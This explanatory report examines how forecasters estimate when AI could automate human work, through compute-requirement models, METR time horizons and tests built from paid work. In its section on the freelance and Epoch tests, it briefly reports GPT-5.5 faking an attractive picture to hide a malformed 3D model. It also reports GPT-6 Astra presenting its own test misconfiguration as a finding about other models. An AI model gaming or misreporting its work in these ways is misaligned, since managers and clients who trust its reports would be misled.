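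Workers may also have good reasons to keep what they know to themselves. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who owns her shop benefits from learning her neighbourhood's tastes even if she falls out with the franchise. If the chain owns the shop and can copy her knowledge, she loses that fallback and has less reason to learn. Mahoney assumes people are paid only for their time. Someone who expected the machine to take her job might reasonably ask for much more than 11 years' wages, or withhold the useful parts of what she knows.

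### Buying knowledge from experts

AI companies already pay for knowledge they can't find on the Web. Much of it comes through firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write difficult problems from their own work, supply reference answers, and set the criteria for grading an AI's attempts. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models.

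Mercor, one of the recruiting firms, said in the same month that it was paying its experts over $1.5 million per day, at an average of more than $85 per hour. That is about $550 million per year for some 6.4 million hours of work. The figures are Mercor's own, and the industry as a whole spends more, but the cheapest row of the table above would still cost nearly 18,000 times Mercor's annual total.

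Companies also buy simulated workplaces, which imitate the software people use at work, such as an email account or a sales database. An AI can practise a task in them thousands of times and get a score for each attempt. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these simulations over the following year.

A third source is finished work. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from their current and past jobs after removing confidential details. Such documents show what a profession's work looks like in practice, but the removed details are often the local knowledge that the Web lacks.

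What these companies are buying is mostly knowledge that a whole profession shares, and at that level the sums are manageable. Suppose a company hired 100 specialists in each of 1,000 occupations for a year of 2,000 hours, at $85 per hour:

1,000 × 100 × 2,000 hours × $85 = $17 billion.

This is far below what the biggest technology companies spend on data centres each year. The collection would still leave out knowledge specific to each hospital ward or warehouse, which new employees usually pick up in their first few months by asking colleagues and making mistakes. A machine that could learn on the job as well as they do would need much less knowledge in advance, but it might need much more compute. Cotra's long-horizon estimates are high largely because they assume that training this ability takes a lot of compute.

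## Assigning a compute requirement to each task

Employers will automate parts of some jobs before any machine can learn every job. To describe this transition, economists and AI forecasters rank all the tasks in the economy by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. They assume that AI can do every task up to some point in the ranking, and that this point rises as developers use more compute, until AI can do them all.

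Davidson illustrates the idea with Hans Moravec's picture of water slowly flooding a landscape of tasks such as arithmetic, chess, driving and science. AI can already do the tasks that are under water. Davidson built this idea into a model of AI progress in 2023. Korinek and Suh used it to study wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), and Epoch AI included it in GATE in 2025.

The models rank tasks by different kinds of compute. Korinek and Suh use the FLOP a machine needs to carry out a task. Davidson and Epoch AI use the compute needed to train a system that can do the task, and Epoch AI adds a separate scale for the compute needed to run the system.

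The three models also start with different shares of tasks already automated, from 61% for Korinek and Suh to 10% for Epoch AI and under 1% for Davidson. Korinek and Suh count everything that machinery of any kind does, and they chose 61% so that workers would begin with about two-thirds of all income. Epoch AI inferred its figure from the share of world output spent on computing. Davidson looked only at AI's revenue. "Half of all tasks" therefore means a different amount of work in each model.

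### Whether there is a hardest task

If each tenfold increase in compute lets machines take over a fifth of the remaining tasks, people still do 11% of the original tasks after ten increases and 1% after twenty, but their share never reaches zero. If each increase instead automates a tenth of the original tasks, machines do all of them after ten increases.

Korinek and Suh compare these two possibilities. In the unbounded case, some tasks are always more complex than machines can manage. If machines can do tasks up to complexity I, the share left for people is

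I^(−λ),

where a larger λ means that fewer tasks are very complex. In the bounded case there is a hardest task, with complexity I_max, and the share left is

1 − log I ÷ log I_max.

They assume that I grows exponentially, as computing power has. In their simulations, the remaining share falls like this:

| Years from the start | Unbounded, losing 1% of the remainder per year | Bounded, full automation in 20 years | Bounded, full automation in 5 years |
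|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 5 | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Wages collapse in both bounded cases but keep rising in the unbounded one. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the work, the scenarios differ mainly in how task complexity is distributed.

Korinek and Suh took the 20 and 5 years from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that machines might match people at everything within 5 to 20 years. They set the hardest task's compute requirement so that their model would reproduce his two dates, rather than estimating it independently. The model is therefore not independent evidence that full automation is 20 years away.

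To justify the bounded case, they cite Carlsmith's work on the brain, whose computing capacity is finite. This is a good argument about running a machine. Someone who works 2,000 hours per year for 40 years works for about 2.9 × 10^8 seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain computation behind that whole career comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 2.9 × 10^8 s ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP,

which an H100 could do in about nine years. If Carlsmith is right, no single person's job can need more than that to carry out, given the right software.

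However, the argument leaves out the cost of obtaining that software. Software for a task could be cheap to run but cost more to train than anybody can afford, and people would then keep doing the task just as if its compute requirement had no upper limit. Korinek and Suh also mention that a society may refuse to automate some work that machines could do, such as that of priests and judges. Such choices explain an endless tail of human tasks more plausibly than unlimited compute requirements do.

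### Davidson's FLOP gap

Davidson fixes two points on the line by guessing that AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and that 10^36 would be enough for all of them. Both figures use 2020 as the base year. "Readily" means that firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. The FLOP gap is the distance between the two points, which is four orders of magnitude.

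The forum post *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* explains that the compute requirements for the tasks in between are interpolated. If the interpolation follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, 10^34 effective FLOP would be enough for 60% of tasks. The calculation doesn't use measurements of any particular task.

Davidson admits that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. He starts with an upper limit. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, and a system already trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP came nowhere near 20% automation, the gap must be smaller than the difference between those two numbers. He gives this difference as 7.5 orders of magnitude, but it is 11.5. He also doubts that 300 times as much compute would have got AI to 20%, which lowers the limit to about 9 orders of magnitude.

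One piece of evidence is the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used about 300 times as much training compute. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from a system that can do a fifth of cognitive work to one that can do all of it. That would take 300 × 300 = 90,000 times as much training compute, or about five orders of magnitude. Readers can try both models to judge how big one such improvement is, but nobody could have checked in 2023 whether two more would be enough.

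Davidson also estimates the gap from differences between human brains. Among people, a brain with 10% more computing power is associated with roughly five more IQ points. Ten times the computing power is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so "extrapolating heroically" gives 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson himself objects that IQ tests compare people with broadly similar abilities, while an AI may be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others. Such an AI could automate plenty of work long before it could do everything, which would make the gap wider.

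Cotra's horizon lengths also suggest a wide gap. If training on ten-second tasks is enough for 20% of the work and the rest needs training on month-long tasks, the horizons alone differ by more than five orders of magnitude. But the gap may be small if jobs are awkward to automate partly. If an AI can do a fifth of what an accountant does on every file, the firm has to reorganise the work around constant handovers, and it may not bother until the AI can do nearly all of it. In that case, an AI that can *readily* perform 20% of the work is already close to one that can perform 100%.

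Davidson estimates that automating all tasks takes four orders of magnitude more compute than automating 20% of them, and considers anything from one to eight plausible. With the requirement for all tasks fixed at 10^36 FLOP, the requirement for 20% could be anywhere from 10^28 to 10^35 FLOP.

### From training compute to a share of tasks

GATE turns the FLOP gap into an explicit formula. Epoch AI assumes that 10% of tasks are automated at the start and that nothing changes until effective compute C reaches a starting point S. From there the share rises to 100% at T, the compute needed for full automation:

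share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S).

The default for T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with 2025 as the base year. To find S, Epoch AI takes the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it puts at 5 × 10^25, or 10^25.7. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The FLOP gap is a fraction of it, 0.55 by default:

0.55 × 10.8 = 5.94, and 36.5 − 5.94 = 30.56.

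Automation therefore starts to rise at about 10^30.56 FLOP. At 10^33, the share is

10% + 90% × (33 − 30.56) ÷ 5.94 ≈ 47%.

(One heading in the paper gives the gap fraction as 0.52, which would lower this to 44%.)

The result depends heavily on the two parameters. Here are the ends of the ranges that Epoch AI considers plausible, changing one parameter at a time:

| Setting | Automation starts to rise at | Share of tasks at 10^33 FLOP |
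|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 10^30.6 | 47% |
| Gap fraction 0.4 | 10^32.2 | 27% |
| Gap fraction 0.8 | 10^27.9 | 64% |
| Full automation at 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 100% |
| Full automation at 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 14% |

The flat stretch at the beginning looks odd because effective compute grows about 70,000-fold, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^30.56, without machines reaching any new tasks. If automation were gradual, machines would reach a few of the tasks that need the least compute over that range. Epoch AI suggests in a footnote that readers can treat the starting point as the point where machines reach 10% or 20% of tasks. The appendix measures the gap from 20%, although the formula starts from 10%.

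C also accounts for runtime compute. A system can often do better if it spends longer on a problem, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Epoch AI assumes that 100 times as much runtime compute can replace ten times as much training compute, up to a limit of 100,000 times the runtime compute. At that limit, a system counts as if it had about 300 times its actual training compute. Automation could then start to rise with a training run of 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^30.56, and a run of 10^33 FLOP could automate 85% of tasks instead of 47%, although many of the added tasks would be very expensive to run.

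### How many digital workers the compute supplies

To find out how expensive, GATE gives every task a position i between 0, the easiest, and 1, the hardest. With Epoch AI's defaults, one digital worker costs at least

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year.

Each step of one-ninth along the line multiplies the cost by ten. Epoch AI assumes that the world had about 10^28 FLOP per year available for running AI at the start of 2025, equal to some 300,000 H100s working nonstop. If all of it went to a single task, it would supply this many digital workers:

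| Position of the task | FLOP per year for one worker | The same in FLOP/s | Digital workers from 10^28 FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 10^15 | 3 × 10^7 | 10 trillion |
| 0.25 | 10^17.25 | 6 × 10^9 | 56 billion |
| 0.5 (middle) | 10^19.5 | 10^12 | 300 million |
| 0.75 | 10^21.75 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 million |
| 1 (hardest) | 10^24 | 3 × 10^16 | 10,000 |

One H100 could do the middle task as fast as 1,000 people. The hardest task would take about 32 H100s, costing roughly $1 million, for each worker replaced.

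These are minimum costs, for a system with enough training. If the task needs more training than the largest run has had, the cost rises by

(training needed ÷ training done)^2.

Suppose the largest training run is 10^33 FLOP and a firm wants to automate a task that needs 10^34. That task is at position 0.62, where a fully trained system would need about an eightieth of an H100 per worker. Because the largest run is ten times too small, the compute needed to run the system rises by a factor of 100, to somewhat more than one H100 per worker. A system trained with 10^34 FLOP could do every task in the economy, but one digital worker at the hardest task would use 10^29 FLOP per year, ten times the world's total compute for running AI in 2025, so such systems would replace hardly anyone doing the hardest tasks.

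### Where the numbers come from

To price the easiest task, Epoch AI looked at one of the first things computers automated, reading printed or handwritten characters. An early neural network needed roughly a million FLOP to recognise a character. At 20 characters per second, that is

10^6 FLOP × 20 per second × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 6 × 10^14 FLOP per year,

which Epoch AI rounds up to 10^15. This is a real measurement of a machine doing paid work.

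For the hardest task, which has no such machine to measure, Epoch AI starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. It raises this by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10^24 FLOP per year, because it considers the brain highly efficient. Epoch AI assigns each task in between a compute requirement based on its position on the line joining character recognition to the brain. The task in the middle was neither measured nor identified.

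The 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation is a rough central value from Cotra's biological anchors. It is about 100 times her median for the medium-horizon anchor, the one she weighted most. Davidson also takes his training requirement from her distribution. In his simulations he raises it by an order of magnitude because she estimated the requirement for transforming the economy, which is easier than doing every cognitive task.

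Cotra's figures are based on 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute from a 2025 baseline. At the halving times of 9 to 16 months that Epoch AI cites, five years of better algorithms would cut the requirement by a factor of 13 to 100. This conversion doesn't appear in the explanation of the default. If it wasn't made, the requirement for full automation is one to two orders of magnitude too high by Epoch AI's own figures, though this is small compared with the range of 10^33 to 10^41.

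Epoch AI chose a gap fraction of 0.55 to match a forecast date. It cites sources that expect AI to be able to automate a lot of work within about ten years, and it estimates that on current trends the largest training run would reach about 10^30.5 FLOP by then. A gap fraction of 0.55 makes automation start to rise at that amount of compute. Converting the starting point back into a date with the same trend therefore returns the ten years that Epoch AI assumed.

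### Why agreement between the two approaches means little

Both Davidson's model and GATE use brain-based estimates to set the compute requirements for the hardest tasks. Any agreement between these task-based models and brain-based ones is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

For example, suppose a developer finishes the training run for full automation in one year and then uses the same computers to run the result. How many digital workers would it have, even at the hardest task? With Epoch AI's defaults the answer is

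10^36.5 FLOP ÷ 10^24 FLOP per worker ≈ 3 trillion.

With Davidson's figures, 10^36 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s to run each worker, it is also about 3 trillion. (Davidson himself gets roughly 10 trillion, with further assumptions.) Both results come from dividing a figure based on Cotra's anchors by one close to Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute, so it is unsurprising that they agree almost exactly, even though the models come from different organisations and one was built by economists and the other by a forecaster.

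Cotra's estimate and GATE's would also agree even if both were badly wrong. Suppose a machine needs 100 times as much compute to match a brain as Carlsmith thought. Under Cotra's formula, training would take about 4,000 times as much compute. If Epoch AI then updated its defaults to match, the hardest task would require 10^26 FLOP per year, full automation would need about 10^40 FLOP, and the share of tasks automated at 10^33 FLOP would fall from 47% to 19%. The two estimates would still agree after this correction.

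The borrowing is still reasonable, because the brain is the only thing known to do the hardest human work, and both sources are open about where their numbers come from. Davidson describes his framework as an extension of Cotra's. However, the task-based results should not be counted as independent support for hers. The task-based models add an account of the period before full automation, when machines can do part of the work, but the evidence for that account is even weaker. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE says that the model's outputs are not Epoch AI's own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

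### Moravec's paradox and the order of the tasks

Moravec pointed out in 1988 that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines, an observation that became known as Moravec's paradox. People see and walk without effort, but a machine needs a great deal of computation to do either. Korinek and Suh explain that vision feels easy because a large part of the brain is dedicated to it. By contrast, a computer adds two numbers with one FLOP, while a person doing the same sum probably uses the equivalent of billions.

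The models rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, not by how hard people find them, so the paradox doesn't refute the idea of a line. But it does mean that nobody can guess the order from salaries or years of schooling. A tax adviser earns more than a cleaner, yet finding a sock under a bed may need far more computation than applying a tax rule. Putting the tasks in order would require measuring the computation each one takes, which is impossible for tasks that no machine can do yet.

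It also casts doubt on using the brain to estimate the compute needed for the hardest task. If a person uses a billion times more computation on a sum than necessary, the brain's total is a very poor guide to what the sum requires. Vision is probably different, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make it efficient. So the 10^24 FLOP per year might be about right if the last task to be automated involves seeing and moving, and much too high if it is something people learned to do only recently, such as proving theorems or drafting contracts. Epoch AI's reason for raising the figure, that the brain is highly efficient, applies to the first kind of task but perhaps not to the second.

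A single ranking also implies that a machine needs only more compute to perform the next task, which is doubtful for physical work. Korinek and Suh argue that physical tasks, too, are limited by computation, as the paradox suggests. A robot that can't load a dishwasher may lack the computation to recognise a wet glass, but it may also lack fingers that can hold one, or enough recordings of people doing the task. Epoch AI lists among GATE's limitations that it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work and that it omits the cost of data, which Epoch expects to be highest for work in the physical world. Davidson avoids part of the problem by counting only cognitive tasks, but in jobs such as plumbing, automating those tasks is of little use unless someone or something can also do the physical work.

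Korinek and Suh suggest giving each kind of work its own distribution. That would help, but it would also require a separate compute figure for the hardest task of each kind, and the human brain provides only one reference point.

### A fixed list of tasks

All three models assume that the set of tasks stays fixed as machines take over more of them. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and machines can do 90 of them. If people then invent 20 more that machines can't do, the automated share falls from 90% to 75%, even though the machines are as capable as before. Epoch AI acknowledges that some economists expect new tasks of this kind to prevent full automation.

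Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic tasks", which are much smaller than the tasks on O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. In their view, new jobs only combine these pieces in new ways. Writing prompts for an AI recently became a job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the reply, and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before.

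If the pieces are basic functions of the brain, there may well be a fixed number of them, but a machine that can do every piece still has to put them together. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Korinek and Suh count keeping track of the overall plan as one of the pieces, and it could easily be harder than all the others.

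GATE also fixes the order in which tasks are automated. Economic incentives can speed up or delay automation, but they can't change which task comes next. In reality, if plumbers became scarce and expensive, firms would put more money into plumbing robots, and plumbing might be automated before lower-paid work that needs less compute. New ideas can also change the order. Epoch AI notes that a new design might do something no earlier system could do, yet save no compute on the tasks that AI already does, and a single measure of effective compute can't represent that.

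Finally, developers may not be able to do large enough training runs to automate every task. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 physical FLOP, a limit that GATE does not include. GATE's default settings cap the efficiency gain from better software at 10,000 times the 2025 level, so if training stopped at 10^28 physical FLOP, the largest run would be 10^32 effective FLOP. Even with the maximum extra runtime compute, machines could then do about 70% of tasks, and people would do the rest until somebody found a different way to train.

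## Reading the requirement from AI performance on human work

Forecasters can avoid brain-based estimates by giving AI systems work that people do and measuring how much of it the systems complete. The requirement is a level of performance, such as finishing a month-long software project or delivering work that a client would pay for. These tests can also cover tasks in the middle of the difficulty range, where Davidson and Epoch AI had to interpolate. But forecasters have to decide what level of performance would be enough, and most of the tests don't provide a FLOP figure.

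### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. (Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns training data, is a different quantity.)

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, nearly all in software or AI research. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

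METR then paid people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one slow worker. If two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

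Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a task of length h has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success.

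METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes, and Windows on Theory gives it an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. On the fitted curve, the odds of success on a task of t minutes are (137/t)^β. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so (137/26)^β = 4 and β is about 0.83. The curve then gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5 |
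|---|---|
| 26% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 26 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 33 seconds |

The last row is an unreliable extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and these are some of the values on it:

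| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR changed the tasks. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 also predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on steepness in the fitted curve. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes.

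When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The 16-hour figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

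### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's work without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

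The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. If the study's tasks were a fair sample of all work, AI could already do most of it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) suggests something very different. It uses 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, such as architectural plans, animated videos, product designs and simple computer games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's work and vote on whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

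At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 of $143,991. The most common problem across the systems was poor quality, which affected 46% of deliverables. 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

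Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from more generous test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their drafts. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 in the original tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

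### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that it scored 2.5% on the freelance projects. The scoring rules explain little of this gap, since both tests count the cases in which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the freelance projects include a lot of 3D modelling, video, audio and design. Suppose an AI matches professionals on 80% of document tasks and 5% of visual ones. It would score 80% on a test made up entirely of documents, but 12.5% on one with nine visual tasks for every document, and both scores could be accurate. Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval results as near parity on certain tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search.

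The freelance projects also require a complete product. A client who orders a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures needs them all to show the same house, whereas a lawyer can judge a memo on its own. AI systems often changed the house between pictures. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

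This also makes it hard to replace human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, though it ranked the models in almost the right order. The gap between automated and human grading is much smaller on GDPval, where OpenAI's automated grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

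GDPval leaves out physical jobs. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work, as well as projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% on the index and still be worse than people at tutoring or managing a project. To estimate the share of the whole economy that AI can do, a forecaster would have to weight the results by how much of each kind of work people do, and then guess how much AI can do of the work the tests leave out.

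Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

That doesn't mean AI could take over 65% of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output, and the missing 35% may include the hardest parts. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however well the rest of it met the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2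 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and again none met the standard for employees.

Epoch dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. An employer's own standard is a more useful threshold than a percentage, although work that satisfies Epoch may not satisfy a hospital.

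### How long a horizon would be enough

Kwa and colleagues use one month of work (167 hours) as their target. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that a system that beats most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also beat them at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might learn how a workplace operates as they do.

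Many jobs require a much shorter horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a call-centre agent who spends the year on five-minute calls has a job with a five-minute horizon. A programmer tracking down a fault in a large system can't split the work this way, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

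The call centre might still need a model with a far longer 50% horizon, because it needs reliability. If GPT-5's curve for software tasks also applied to phone calls, the model would handle 94% of five-minute calls correctly. The errors might be tolerable if customers only had to call again, but not if the model sent their refunds to strangers.

To turn a horizon into a share of all work, a forecaster also needs to know how common long tasks are. Windows on Theory assumes that the share of tasks longer than T shrinks in proportion to 1/T, an assumption it calls "not really justified". If half the tasks in an industry take longer than eight hours, then 2.4% take longer than a month, and a horizon of 400 hours would cover 99% of them. If the share instead shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1/T from the same eight-hour starting point, 11% of tasks take longer than a month, and covering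 99% requires a horizon of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years.

A long horizon may also be unnecessary. Windows on Theory points out that people already divide big projects into pieces that fit into a day, a week or a month. A system that can do every piece and pass on what the next one requires might continue indefinitely. If so, there is some horizon beyond which longer tasks are no harder, though nobody knows how long it is.

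The calculation assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds for METR's software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as projects took people longer. Models may finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The best model succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected. But on this evidence, a single time horizon would be a poor summary of what AI can do across remote work, and a model with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks might not be able to complete a month-long animation or architecture project.

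METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to extend the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in those areas but quite different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For full automation, AI would have to meet the requirement even in the area where its horizon is shortest.

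### When half right is good enough

A 50% success rate sounds useless for a job, but it can save time if somebody can check the result cheaply. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to write a piece of code and ten minutes to check an AI's version. If the AI succeeds half the time, she spends

10 minutes + 50% × 120 minutes = 70 minutes

on average, and saves 50. If checking takes more than an hour, she would do better to write the code herself. In general, trying the AI first saves time as long as checking takes less than the success rate times the time needed to do the work.

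Running the AI several times helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. With an independent 50% chance, five attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore let it complete at most about two-thirds of these tasks, and somebody would still have to recognise the successful attempts.

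The comparison is less favourable to AI on the freelance projects. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% and the average price of $633, giving every project to the AI first would save about $100 per project in freelancers' fees, assuming it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but an attempt that used its full budget would cost $150. The index's own measure of cost savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", doesn't count money spent on failed attempts.

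People also fail at METR's tasks. Of the 558 timed human attempts at the longer ones, 286 (51%) succeeded. Some people may have given up because they were doing unfamiliar work on contract, so this doesn't mean that professionals fail at half of their normal work. But a model with a 50% success rate may be closer to human performance than it seems. It would be unreasonable to require a 99% success rate from a model on a task where a skilled newcomer often fails, unless the model's failures do more damage or are harder to notice.

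The 80% horizon is a compromise between these considerations. In the original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds two or three doublings to a forecast. Windows on Theory predicts that even the horizon for near-perfect reliability will grow at a similar rate, because models almost always succeed on short enough tasks. METR expects the same but hasn't measured it.

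### What clean tasks leave out

METR's tasks have complete instructions, and a program can score the results. Real work often involves other people, limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 such features. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. METR later found that success rates are also substantially lower when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

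However, Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Windows on Theory suggests that messiness shortens the horizon by the same factor for every model. If that factor were ten, a model would need a horizon of 1,670 hours on clean tasks to do a month of ordinary work. The extra 3.3 doublings would delay models from reaching that point but not prevent it. But even the messiest of METR's tasks were fairly tidy, and none of them required months of dealing with an unhappy customer, so the factor could be larger for work that nobody has tested.

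Experience with a particular workplace also greatly affects how long a task takes. When METR tried tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only 27 to 96 minutes of an insider's work, and a month of an insider's work may require a horizon of 5 to 18 months. This was a small test on one organisation's code, and the factor may be quite different elsewhere.

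A model could close some of this gap by reading the company's files and past messages, which it can do much faster than a new employee. The rest is the kind of knowledge Mahoney wanted people to dictate, such as why a colleague wrote a strange piece of code or which customer always changes his mind. A horizon measured on self-contained tasks doesn't include the cost of collecting that knowledge.

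### From indistinguishable text to a FLOP figure

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", a way to estimate the compute needed for a task without using the brain. If a careful judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model's papers must be about as good, so the model can do that task. Barnett and Besiroglu used scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need to reach that point.

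Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because nobody's writing is completely predictable. A scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 separates this unavoidable error from the model's excess error, g, which shrinks as training compute grows. g is also the average amount of evidence a judge gets from each token of human writing when trying to tell whether a person or the model wrote it.

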